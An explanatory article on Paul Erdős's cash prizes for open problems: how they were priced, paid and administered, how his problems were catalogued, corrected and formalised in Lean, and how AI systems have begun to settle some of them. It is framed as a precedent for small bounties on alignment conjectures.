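# Erdős's cash prizes for open problems as a precedent for small bounties on alignment conjectures

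## What did Erdős offer, and who pays now?

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers, chiefly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. For years he travelled from one colleague's home to another, handing out problems wherever he went. An Erdős problem is any question that he posed or popularised. For hundreds of them, he promised money to whoever settled the question first. These Erdős prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to several thousand dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), and he paid them out of his own pocket. MacTutor's *The Anna and Lajos Erdős Prize in Mathematics* describes an unrelated award for younger Israeli mathematicians, which was called the "Erdős Prize" until 1996.

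A foundation in Iowa still honours Erdős's prizes after his death, and since 2025 AI systems have begun to settle some of the problems. The prizes are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because some open questions in alignment theory look, on paper, rather like Erdős problems. A small bounty (a publicly promised payment, from tens to a few thousand dollars, for settling one stated question) would be a cheap way to get strangers to work on them. Whether Erdős's record suggests this would work depends a good deal on how his prizes worked in practice.

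Erdős adapted an existing custom of offering prizes for problems. In the 1930s and 1940s, a group of mathematicians met at the Scottish Café in Lwów, then in Poland and now the Ukrainian city of Lviv, to set each other problems. They wrote on the marble table tops, but the staff cleaned them at night, so the group began keeping a notebook, the Scottish Book. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math*, people who posed problems there would often offer a bottle of wine or a good meal for a solution. Erdős offered cash instead and put many of his offers in print, so people who had never met him could find them and try to win.

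### Conjectures, proofs and Lean

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone believes to be true but nobody has proved. Precision matters more here than belief, because the terms must be defined clearly enough that people who disagree about whether the statement is true still interpret it the same way. Many Erdős problems are conjectures in this sense. Others ask for a value or a formula and become conjectures once somebody proposes an answer.

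Either a proof or a counterexample settles a conjecture. A proof derives it by logical steps from accepted axioms and earlier theorems. A counterexample is a case in which the statement fails, and one is enough to disprove a claim about all cases. Supporting evidence can't settle a conjecture, however much of it there is. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points at unit distance until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Very occasionally, the standard axioms of mathematics (known as ZFC) can neither prove nor refute a conjecture. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems (2026) uses a snapshot from 17 October 2026 that lists 1,221 Erdős problems, of which 576 count as resolved (proved, disproved or otherwise solved). Three are labelled "independent of ZFC".

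Lean is software that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician writes the problem in Lean's language, which produces a formal statement, and then writes the proof in the same language. Lean accepts a step only if it follows logically from earlier steps or from theorems already in its library. Once Lean accepts the whole proof, nobody has to read it to know that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, expresses confidence in Lean only on that condition. It adds that Lean itself surely contains bugs, though it expects them to let through a false proof very rarely. Writing a proof in Lean can also take a lot of work. The unit-distance counterexample took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines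 of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to the library. As of Willems's snapshot, 318 of the 1,221 problems had a solution in Lean.

An alignment conjecture is a conjecture whose truth is meant to bear on whether AI systems can be made to do what people intend. For example, it might state that every agent meeting certain mathematical conditions will leave its own off-switch alone, with "agent", "leave alone" and the conditions all defined. A proof would settle that statement as firmly as one in number theory, but it would not show whether real AI systems meet the conditions. Erdős problems don't raise this further question, because they aren't expected to apply to anything outside mathematics.

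The precedent is still attractive because a sponsor who promises money for a proof does not have to pick a researcher in advance, pays nothing for failed attempts, and can judge the result without caring who produced it. This works only if the sponsor can write the question down. *AI safety prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks prizes for compute verification (ways of checking what AI data centres are doing) as the most promising because what is needed can be specified in technical detail, and it is pessimistic about prizes for alignment science. *Erdős Problems in Algorithmic Probability*, a contest on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears, offered $1,000 for the best submission in each category. The organisers were honouring Erdős's probabilistic method, a proof technique, rather than his prizes, and they judged entries on clarity, correctness and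 concision. That is closer to an essay competition than to an Erdős prize, which went to whoever settled the question, regardless of how elegant the solution was.

### The prices

The table gives nine prizes across the range. "Listed as open" means that the problem was labelled open in erdosproblems.com, a database the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched in 2023. The label means that nobody had found a solution in a search, though one may exist.

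| Prize | The problem in plain words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | Colour every link of a complete network red or blue. A copy of any sparse network on n points must appear in a single colour once the complete network has some fixed multiple of n points. | Choonbum Lee proved it (published 2017) |
| $100 | The growth rate of the Ramsey numbers (defined below) settles down to a limit. | Listed as open |
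| $250 | Nearly n³ points can be linked in red and blue with no all-red group of 4 and no all-blue group of n. | Mattheus and Verstraete proved it in 2023 |
| $500 | Among any 2^(n−2) + 1 points, no three on a line, some n form a convex polygon (the "happy ending" problem). | Listed as open |
| $500 | In every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, the running sums over evenly spaced terms (the d-th, 2d-th, 3d-th and so on) exceed any bound. | Terence Tao proved it in 2015 |
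| $500 | Among n points in the plane, barely more than n pairs can lie at distance exactly 1. | An OpenAI model disproved it in 2026 |
| $1,000 | A subset of the numbers 1 to N without k evenly spaced members makes up a vanishing share of them as N grows. | Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1974 |
| $5,000 | Any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced runs of every length. | Listed as open |
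| $10,000 | Some gaps between successive primes beat the lower bound then known by as large a factor as one likes. | Two groups proved it in 2014 |

The $10,000 offer was the largest Erdős ever made, according to *Large gaps between prime numbers* (2017), an abstract for a talk on the solution. He thought the sum was perhaps a little rash when he first offered it.

What did a price mean? Ronald Graham, a mathematician and close friend, described to Quanta Magazine how Erdős would set one. He had thought about a problem for a while without seeing how to solve it, and would muse: "Maybe it's a $25 problem or possibly a $100 problem." It was a guess at difficulty, made by someone who had usually tried the problem himself. Bloom, in his notes to the database, calls the prices often a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős thought a problem was. Other mathematicians read them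 in the same way. When D. R. Heath-Brown reviewed Erdős's *Some solved and unsolved problems of mine in number theory* (1985), he picked out the problem with the smallest prize and added, in brackets and with a question mark, that it was presumably the easiest. (It asks whether three successive gaps between primes steadily grow or steadily shrink infinitely often.)

Erdős himself was more careful about what the money showed. As Fan Chung and Graham's website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* paraphrases him, he divided problems into "marshmallows", which give a few moments of pleasure, and "acorns", from which a whole theory can grow. He admitted that there is often no hint of which kind an innocent-looking problem is, and he could not guarantee that his favourites were acorns. But the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of them, and these had often gained a cash reward in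 that time. He took this as a sign that they might need new ideas. On this account the reward partly reflects how long a problem has gone unsolved, so it is a fair guide to old problems but a weak one to problems that few people have tried.

Bloom remarks that Erdős was also not always consistent about prize amounts, and where the record conflicts, Bloom lists the highest amount he can find. Erdős put $300 on one form of the unit-distance bound in a text of 1982 and only $250 on the same form in texts of 1983 and 1985. He offered $500 for a related question, whether some point in every set must have many different distances to the others, but did not make clear whether one such point would be enough or whether he wanted a great many. Inflation also makes prizes from different decades hard to compare. The American Mathematical Society (2015) dates the $500 for the problem about sequences of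 +1s and −1s to the 1950s, when that sum would have bought what several thousand dollars buy now.

### One problem, several prices: the Ramsey limit

Erdős's pricing was most detailed for the Ramsey numbers. When every pair of m points is joined by a red or blue link, R(k) is the smallest m that guarantees k points whose links to one another are all the same colour. For example, R(3) = 6 means that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, while a group of five may not. R(4) is 18, and R(5) is unknown.

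The exact values are out of reach, but rough bounds are not hard to prove. Erdős and George Szekeres showed that R(k) is at most the binomial coefficient "2k−2 choose k−1", which is less than 4^k. Erdős published a lower bound in 1947, using a counting argument. A group of k points has k(k−1)/2 links, so if the links among m points are coloured at random, the chance that all the links in a given group match is 2 × 2^(−k(k−1)/2). If this chance times the number of groups of k points among the m is below 1, then at least one colouring has no matching group, and R(k) is larger than m. This holds for m up to roughly (√2)^k, so R(k) lies between about (√2)^k and 4^k.

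The k-th root of R(k) measures how fast R(k) grows. If R(k) were exactly c^k, the root would equal c, the factor by which the Ramsey number multiplies each time k goes up by one. The root is about 1.82 for k = 3 and about 2.06 for k = 4. For large k, the two bounds put it between √2 (about 1.41) and 4. Since 2023, two groups of mathematicians have lowered the upper limit, first to 4 − 1/128 and then to about 3.80. Nobody has proved that the root converges, so it could in principle keep moving up and down within that interval forever.

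Erdős priced the possible outcomes separately:

- For a proof that the limit exists he offered $100.
- For its value he offered more. Chung and Graham's page on the problem, Erdös' Problems on Graphs' *Does the Ramsey limit exist?*, gives $250, and so has the database. But when Erdős (1985), in *Welcoming Address*, opened a conference on random graphs in Poznań, he put it at $500, remarking that this probably broke the minimum wage act.
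- For a proof that the limit does not exist he offered $1,000, and added that "this is really a joke", since the limit certainly exists.

So the largest prize was for the outcome he thought impossible. He did the same with a related question, whether R(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of k × 2^(k/2). According to *Problem #1029*, he offered $100 in 1993 for a proof and $1,000 for a disproof, called the larger offer "to some extent phoney", and conceded that he had been wrong before. If he thought a disproof had one chance in a thousand, the $1,000 offer had an expected cost of $1. The figure works as a public statement of confidence, with a modest penalty for being wrong, but it is useless as a measure of difficulty.

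With the happy ending problem he went the other way and offered $500 for a proof and only $100 for a disproof. He may have done so because one finite arrangement of points without the required polygon would refute that conjecture, and a lucky search might find one without teaching anybody much. No finite amount of data, by contrast, could show that the Ramsey limit fails to exist. A single dollar figure next to a problem's name doesn't show which answer it is for.

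### Who pays

While Erdős lived, he made the offers, decided whether a solution counted, and paid the prizes himself. He owned almost nothing and gave away most of what he earned. The first large sum he paid out was $1,000, to Szemerédi in 1974.

After Erdős died in 1996, Graham took over the prizes and controlled a small fund that Erdős had left for them. Graham and his wife, Chung, published a book in 1998 that collected about 200 of the graph-theory problems. Some two decades later, Graham told Quanta Magazine that they had paid out on three. He also put $5,000 of his own money toward the $10,000 prime-gap prize. An entry on the Ramsey limit in an online collection of open problems, mdevos (2007), *Diagonal Ramsey numbers*, describes the prizes as "now provided by Graham", which was nearly accurate by then.

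Erdős both paid the prizes and judged whether a result had earned one, and the happy ending problem shows how hard that judgment can be. In the early 1930s, Esther Klein noticed that any five points, no three on a line, include four that form a convex quadrilateral. Erdős and George Szekeres conjectured that 2^(n−2) + 1 points are enough to guarantee a convex polygon with n corners, which gives 5 points for four corners and 9 for five. They showed that no smaller number will do. (Klein and Szekeres later married, hence the problem's name.) Their upper bound grew like 4^n, and nobody improved on that rate for some eighty years. Then Andrew Suk proved an upper bound of 2^((1+o(1))n), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This established the correct base of the exponential but not the exact formula, and the ratio between Suk's bound and the conjectured number could still grow without limit.

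Graham admired the result and told Quanta Magazine that he would like to reward it somehow, but he did not pay. He said that if he gave a prize for this, "it's hard to know where to draw the line".

Erdős had been less strict with his own money. One of his best-known conjectures, made with Vance Faber and László Lovász, concerns n complete networks of n points each, any two of which share at most one point. It says that n colours are enough to colour all the points so that linked points always differ. In 1992 Jeff Kahn proved that this can be done with slightly more than n colours, where the extra colours become a negligible fraction of n as n grows. This was a near-miss much like Suk's, and Erdős gave him $100 as a "consolation prize". The difference probably has more to do with whose money it was than with the mathematics. Erdős could be generous on a whim without explaining himself, but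 Graham was carrying out another man's promises, and every exception would have given the next claimant an argument.

Graham died in 2020. The Combinatorics Foundation now manages the prizes, and Steve Butler, a mathematician at Iowa State University, handles the claims there. Most people now come across the prizes in Bloom's database, but he has no say over them. In his notes, he answers "No" to the question of whether he will pay for a solution.

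The rules fit on one short web page, the Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems*. The Foundation undertakes to honour the rewards "within reason", on these terms:

- The offer must appear in a publication by Erdős himself. Lectures, rumours and other second-hand reports do not count.
- The mathematical community must have confirmed and accepted the solution. At the very least this means publication in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, so a proof that exists only as a Lean file or a forum post does not qualify.
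- Nobody may have published a solution in a similar venue before.

A claimant sends Butler the evidence. The Foundation says that no person or organisation is legally obliged to pay. It may award all, part or none of a prize, and it may split one among several people who supplied essential pieces of a solution.

The first rule excludes some of what Erdős promised, since he priced problems in conversation and must have made offers that never reached print. It can also work in a claimant's favour. Anyone who finds the value of the Ramsey limit can cite the Poznań address, published in a volume of the *Annals of Discrete Mathematics*, to ask for $500 instead of the $250 in the usual lists. Someone who showed that the limit does not exist might cite a documented $1,000 offer that Erdős himself called a joke, and Butler would have to decide whether it falls "within reason".

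## How were the problems stated, corrected and kept track of?

The Foundation wants to see an offer in print, so a claimant has to find it in Erdős's papers. For decades, anyone who wanted to know what problems he had posed also had to search his writings. He put his problems in more than a thousand papers and in letters to colleagues, and he often repeated a favourite in slightly different words. Quanta Magazine reports that an institute in Hungary had scanned many of the papers, but nobody had gathered the problems in one place.

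The most extensive early collection was Chung and Graham's 1998 book on the graph problems. According to Kovač's 2025 lecture slides, *The problem-solving legacy of Paul Erdős*, Chung's students put a web version with 170 problems online in 2010. Its editors at the University of California, San Diego, describe the site, *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, as a "living version" of the book, with the history, progress, references and sometimes the prize for each problem. It leaves out number theory, one of Erdős's main interests.

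Thomas Bloom, who works at the intersection of number theory and combinatorics, found it hard to tell which of Erdős's problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use. He put it on a website, with code written by ChatGPT, so that he could reach it from anywhere, and thought that maybe nobody else would look at it. He hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

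Bloom says he includes a problem if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for it. Any other problem usually has to make sense on its own, which rules out a remark like "can this be improved?" after a technical lemma. He also includes other people's problems that Erdős liked and repeated.

| Date | Problems in the database | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A couple of hundred | | Quanta Magazine |
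| April 2025 | 946 | 333 | Kovač |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | Feng and colleagues (introduced below) |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | Willems |

The "solved" column is a poor measure of new mathematics, because Bloom added many problems that somebody had already solved. A better measure is the number of problems Bloom moved from open to solved, which was 111 between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of those moves only meant that somebody had found or checked an old proof. Kovač also counts 58 preprints since the start of 2024 that dealt at least partly with listed problems.

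The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Kovač quotes, thinks a list has this effect because it lowers the "friction" of finding an interesting question and learning where it stands. People can then scan hundreds of problems for ones they can solve quickly instead of thinking for years about one. Tao himself would pick a random problem for fun. A few times that led to a paper, but more often he worked out why the problem was hard and gave up.

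In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section under each problem, again using code from ChatGPT. Most problems drew at most one comment, but the sections gave strangers a place to report errors, and there turned out to be many.

### Lost solutions

Problem #333 concerns sets of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that the set's share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. The question is whether, for every such set A, there is a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, and the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N. √N is the natural comparison because b numbers have only about b²/2 pair sums, so a B that had to produce a fixed share of the numbers up to N would need at least a fixed multiple of √N members.

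In 1980 Erdős and Graham asked whether every set A of density zero can be produced by a sparse set B. Here B produces A if every member of A is a sum of two members of B, and B is sparse if the number of its members up to N is a vanishing fraction of √N. The answer is no, and it follows from a theorem Erdős and D. J. Newman had published in 1977. They proved that for almost every set of n numbers up to N, any B that produces it has at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. If n is about N^0.6, the set is a vanishing share of the numbers up to N, but n/log N is still larger than √N/2 once N is large, so B needs at least √N/2 members. Combining such sets at larger and larger values of N, spaced far apart, gives an infinite A of density zero that no sparse B can produce.

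The database entry, *Problem #333*, now notes that Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked the theorem. Nobody else had connected it to the problem either. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof that he and a friend had got from GPT-5.2, believing this was the first Erdős problem an AI had settled on its own. A few hours later another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly and said he had now made this mistake twice.

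The user who corrected him belonged to a Google DeepMind team that already knew the answer, because its AI system had found the 1977 theorem. The team had run the system on all 700 problems listed as open in early December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

They also came across #1089, which asks how many points in d-dimensional space are enough to guarantee at least n different distances between them. For n = 2 the answer is d + 2, because d + 1 points can all be the same distance apart (as in an equilateral triangle in the plane) but d + 2 points can't. Erdős asked whether, for a fixed n, this number divided by d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d grows. It does, and the limit is 1/(n−1)!. Two mathematicians had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American's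 *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* credits Google's Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues, who ran the system, write that their human experts found it after the AI had produced its own solution.

A problem can be listed as open after very little searching. The working definition that Feng and colleagues quote requires only that one professional mathematician has looked on the internet. Eight of their 700 problems already had solutions in the literature. The true number was certainly higher, since they looked closely only at problems for which the AI had produced a promising answer, and OpenAI had announced ten such finds that October. Bloom tells visitors to do their own search before working seriously on a problem.

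Under the Foundation's rules, the solver bears the risk that a forgotten earlier solution exists. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their project came after they knew a proof was correct, when they had to find out whether it was new and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant. For a $50 bounty, searching for an earlier solution could easily cost more than the prize.

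### One problem, two answers

Bloom often found Erdős's wording hard to follow or needlessly long, so he rewrites the problems in what he considers their most elegant form. He lists the original sources beside each problem so that readers can check his version, and asks them to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. Where Erdős was vague, Bloom has to choose a meaning, and the choice can matter a lot.

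**Problem #124** starts with a list of all the powers of some different whole numbers, the bases, each at least 3. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of different items on the list, provided the fractions 1/(d−1) for the bases d add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős left unclear whether the list includes d⁰ = 1.

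If it does, the answer is yes, and the proof is short. For 3, 4 and 7 the list in increasing order is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion says that sums of items from the list reach every whole number if the list starts at 1 and no item is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the items before it. For any item P and each base d, the powers of d that come before P add up to (Q−1)/(d−1), where Q is the next power of d and is at least P. Adding over all the bases gives at least (P−1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d−1). Those fractions add up to at least 1, so the total is at least P−1 and the list meets the criterion.

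This argument fails if the list starts at d itself. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The same estimate now guarantees only that the items before P add up to at least P−4, and Brown's criterion needs P−1. The bases must also have no common factor, because every sum would be a multiple of that factor. The question is then whether only finitely many numbers are missed, which is much harder to answer. *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) posed this version, but in two of the three papers where Erdős stated the problem, he left out the condition that makes it hard.

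In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave #124 to Aristotle, an AI theorem prover made by the startup Harmonic. Within hours it had a proof of the easy version, checked in Lean. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Bloom accepted this as a correct proof of a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now has separate formal statements for the two versions, and lists Alexeev as the solver of the easy one and nobody for the hard one.

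**Problem #741** concerns a set A for which A+A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has positive density. It asks whether A can always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁+A₁ and A₂+A₂ both have positive density too. As it stood in January 2026, the database entry, *Problem #741*, did not specify which of the three common kinds of density it meant. The exact density of a set is the limit of its share of the numbers up to N as N grows, and some sets have no such limit. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up about 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 11% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. The upper density is the highest level that the share keeps coming back to (5/9 here), and the lower density is the lowest (1/9).

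In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper on a benchmark built from the problems, Adamczewski and Bloom report that a Google DeepMind system then disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The statement is still open for lower density.

The two results don't conflict. The set A that disproves the exact version has a sumset A+A with positive exact density, and therefore positive upper density. By the theorem for upper density, A can then be split into two parts whose sumsets both have positive upper density. If both sumsets also had exact densities, this split would satisfy the exact version and A would not be a counterexample. So at least one of them must lack an exact density, and only the exact version rules that out.

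If someone had offered $100 for Problem #741, one claimant could have submitted a correct proof and another a correct disproof, each based on a different reading of the problem. The database now counts the problem as solved, but a sponsor would still have had to decide whom to pay, and Erdős is no longer alive to say which reading he meant.

Erdős sometimes made the mistake himself. In one 1995 paper, he left out a limit on the size of the graph in #75, a question about infinite graphs, although he had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. Bloom copied the faulty version accurately. The DeepMind system then solved that version, and its makers learned only from outside experts that it was not the intended question.

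In that project Feng and colleagues graded 200 of the AI's answers and found 63 that were technically correct, but only 13 that addressed the question Erdős had intended. Most of the other 50 came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had told the AI about the conventions Bloom sets out on his site, so not all of them count against the database. Still, on these figures, someone who pays for any technically correct answer would be paying for the wrong question about four times out of five.

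### Writing a problem in Lean

A formal statement removes this kind of ambiguity, since Lean requires every term to be defined. In May 2025, Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures, an open library of such statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 7,559 statements in the library, of which 3,424 come from Erdős problems. That is nearly three statements for every problem in the database, because contributors also formalize special cases, variants and simple tests. Only 827 of the Erdős statements are open research questions.

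Anyone who writes a problem in Lean has to settle details that mathematicians normally leave to the reader's judgment, such as whether the claim covers every N or only large N, whether zero is a whole number (in Lean it is), and which trivial cases are excluded. Problem #978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k−2)-power-free", which means that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. After several attempts to formalise it, people added three conditions: k must be larger than 3, k must not be a power of two, and no prime's (k−2)th power may divide every value of f. Without the last condition, the answer could be no for a reason unrelated to the question. Bloom's site now includes these conditions in the problem statement.

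Questions that ask for a value raise a different difficulty. In the library, whoever writes the statement leaves one blank for the answer and another for the proof that it is right. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to judge whether the answer is useful. For example, Erdős's larger offer on the Ramsey limit was for its value. Once somebody had proved that the limit exists, a claimant could enter "the limit of the k-th root of R(k)" as the value, and Lean would accept it.

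Formal statements can also be wrong. By the time of the paper, the library's contributors had fixed 291 that did not match the intended problem.

| What went wrong | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The author mistranslated the problem, for instance by dropping a condition | 140 | One open problem lost a condition that was in the original text, and the result was easy to disprove. |
| Lean's definitions differ from the usual ones | 103 | A statement required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. Lean gives every polynomial endless zeros above its top term, and zero is even, so no polynomial qualified. |
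| The source relied on an unwritten convention | 23 | The mathematician Ben Green meant a question for large N only, and the formal version covered every N. |
| The wording changed as people repeated the problem | 15 | #918 wants the smaller pieces of a network to need *at most* as many colours as there are whole numbers. A later paper dropped "at most", but a piece stripped of its links needs only one colour, so no network qualified. |
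| Lean read the notation differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket changed the meaning of #1054. |
| The source itself contained a mathematical mistake | 1 | #728 |

Of the 291 errors, 252 (87%) arose in the translation into Lean, and the other 39 came from the original text. These counts include only the errors that people found. When the library's maintainers later audited a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, they found 14 that were unfaithful to the original, even though human reviewers had passed them. Four of the 14 could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than the real claim. The maintainers treat 14 as a minimum.

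The maintainers' best way of catching errors is to run AI provers regularly on the whole library, trying to prove and to disprove each statement. When an open problem is solved suspiciously easily, somebody checks the wording. The maintainers also inspect by hand every claimed solution to an open problem, since the proof may settle only a faulty version. Lean doesn't help find overlooked solutions, though. Of 100 open statements that the maintainers froze as a test set, people later found that three had already been settled in the literature.

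Freezing a formal statement also lets a sponsor offer a prize for an exact text, cited by file name and version, so that nobody can argue afterwards about what the text was. But the sponsor would then owe the money for a proof of that text even if the text contained mistakes, unless the offer left room for judgment. Graham and Butler reserved that judgment for themselves, which seems wise given #124.

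### How van Doorn and Tao came to work together

People correct many of these mistakes in the comments on Bloom's site. For example, the longer version of #978 came out of a discussion there. The comments have also brought together people who would probably never have met otherwise.

Wouter van Doorn works for a company that handles customer support for other companies. About ten years earlier he had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics in Belgium. In October 2025 he left the first comment on Problem #1102, and early the next month he posted an argument, worked out without AI, that made some progress towards an answer. Later that day Tao replied that he had found a flaw. After a quick exchange, Tao accepted the argument, writing, "I see how your argument works now. Nice!" Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that they could not have worked together without the site and its comments.

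One of the questions Erdős asked in 1981 concerns sequences of whole numbers with what he called property P. A sequence has this property if, whatever number n you add to every term, only finitely many of the results are squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides them (30 is squarefree, but 18 is not, because 9 divides it). Erdős thought that such a sequence must probably grow fairly fast, but he had no results. By December, van Doorn and Tao (2025) had proved in *Growth rates of sequences governed by the squarefree properties of their translates* that it need not. It can grow almost as slowly as one likes, provided that its density is zero.

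The construction is simple in hindsight. It starts with numbers a for which a+1 is a multiple of 4. From some point on, a+2 must also be a multiple of 9, and later a+3 must be a multiple of 25, and so on through the squares of the primes. The number 7 meets the first two conditions, since 8 is a multiple of 4 and 9 is a multiple of 9, and so does every 36th number after it. For every n, the condition on a+n eventually applies, and from then on a+n is never squarefree. Each new condition thins out the sequence, but you can delay it for as long as you like, so the sequence can stay dense for a very long time.

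They also corrected Erdős's text. At one point it has "n" with the subscript 7k+1 where he must have meant the next term of the sequence, and they treat this as a typing error. They also dealt with a question that Erdős said he had formulated while writing, and for which he "must ask the indulgence of the reader if it turns out to be trivial". He asked whether there is an infinite sequence in which every term, when divided by the square of any prime p, leaves a remainder of at least 1 and less than p²/2. The sum of any two terms would then always be squarefree, because their remainders would add up to something between 0 and p². The question is trivial, and the answer is no. For any large enough term a, some prime p has its square between a and 2a, so dividing a by p² leaves a remainder of a, which is more than p²/2.

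## What came of the prize problems that were solved?

By early 2026, AI systems had solved enough of the simpler Erdős problems that some observers thought all Erdős problems were trivial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Bloom responded with a blog post, "Top 10 Erdős Problems", to show that many of them had led to deep methods over decades. Four prize problems illustrate his point, though one of them may not count as solved.

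### Evenly spaced numbers ($1,000)

The numbers 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 form an arithmetic progression, a run of evenly spaced numbers. In 1936 Erdős and Paul Turán conjectured that for every length k and every positive share δ, however small, every set of at least δN whole numbers between 1 and N contains k evenly spaced members once N is large enough. Tao's *What is good mathematics?* traces their interest partly to the older question of whether the primes contain runs of every length.

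Klaus Roth proved the three-term case in 1953. *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, summarizes the proof in a few lines. The proof measures how strongly the set lines up with each regular wave. If the set lines up with none of them, it is spread out much like a random set, and a random set of that size contains many three-term progressions. If it does line up with some wave, it must be denser along some long progression than it is overall, and the argument then repeats within that progression. The density rises each time and cannot exceed 1, so the process has to stop, and it stops only when it finds a three-term progression.

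Szemerédi proved the conjecture for every k, and his work on it produced the regularity lemma, which turned out to matter more than the theorem. Roughly, the lemma shows that every large network of points and links consists of a few pieces, most of which look random to each other. Two groups of points, A and B, form an ε-uniform pair if the links between them are spread evenly, meaning that whenever you pick at least a share ε of each group, the density of links between your picks is within ε of one fixed number. For any ε, the lemma guarantees that you can divide any network into a limited number of groups so that all but a share ε of the pairs are ε-uniform. The limit depends on ε but not on the size of the network.

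A combinatorialist's comment on *The Hungarian Combinatorics from an Advanced Standpoint* (2013), a blog post hostile to the field, sketched the proof of Szemerédi's regularity lemma. The proof starts with any division of a network into about 1/ε equal groups. If too many pairs of groups are uneven, each uneven pair contains two subsets whose link density differs noticeably from that of the whole pair. Cutting the groups along all of these subsets raises the average squared link density by at least ε⁵. Since that average can't exceed 1, the process ends within 1/ε⁵ rounds. Each round can increase the number of groups exponentially, so the final bound on that number is a tower of powers of 2. Gowers proved that some networks do need a bound of this kind.

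The lemma also gives a new proof of Roth's theorem. It implies that if you must delete at least εn² links to remove every triangle from an n-point network, then the network has at least cn³ triangles, where c is positive and depends only on ε. For a set A of numbers up to N with no three evenly spaced members, the proof starts with three rows of points, numbered 1 to N, 1 to 2N and 1 to 3N.

- Link x in the first row to y in the second if y−x is in A.
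- Link y to z in the third row if z−y is in A.
- Link x to z if (z−x)/2 is in A.

Each triangle gives three members of A, and one of them, (z−x)/2, is the average of the other two, so the three are evenly spaced. Since A has no true runs, all three must be the same number a, and the triangle is x, x+a, x+2a. There are N|A| such triangles, where |A| is the size of A. No two share a link, so removing them all means deleting at least N|A| links. If A held a fixed share of the numbers up to N, N|A| would be a fixed share of n², and the network would have to contain at least a fixed multiple of N³ triangles. It contains only N|A|, which is at most N², so no such A exists for large N.

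Other mathematicians later proved Szemerédi's theorem in quite different ways. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg used ergodic theory, which studies the effect of applying one transformation repeatedly. He turned the set of numbers into a region of such a system and showed that, for some n, the region must overlap with copies of itself shifted by n steps, 2n steps and so on. His proof gave no estimate of how large N has to be, but his approach gave the first proofs of higher-dimensional versions of the theorem. Gowers returned to Roth's method and replaced its waves, which are too crude for runs of four or more, with measures that also detect more complicated patterns. In 2001 he obtained the first reasonable estimate for every k, showing that a set of whole numbers up to N without a k-term run has at most about N/(log log N)^c members, where c is a small constant that depends on k.

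Ben Green and Tao answered the question about primes in a 2008 paper. Szemerédi's theorem does not apply to the primes directly, because their share of the numbers up to N shrinks like 1/log N. Green and Tao showed that the primes make up a fixed share of a larger set, and that this set is random enough for the theorem to hold inside it.

Tao, in *A quantitative ergodic theory proof of Szemerédi's theorem*, credits the theorem with spurring research in graph theory, ergodic theory, Fourier analysis and number theory. According to Kovač, 509 papers in the *Mathematical Reviews* database had cited Szemerédi's paper by April 2025. Szemerédi won the Abel Prize in 2012 for work that Quanta Magazine describes as stemming mainly from the problem this theorem solved.

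### The $5,000 problem

Erdős's best-known open prize problem is a stronger version of the same conjecture. It covers every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity, such as the primes (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on grows without limit). Erdős thought this conjecture was the "only way to approach" the question about primes. Green and Tao answered that question another way, and the conjecture is still unproved.

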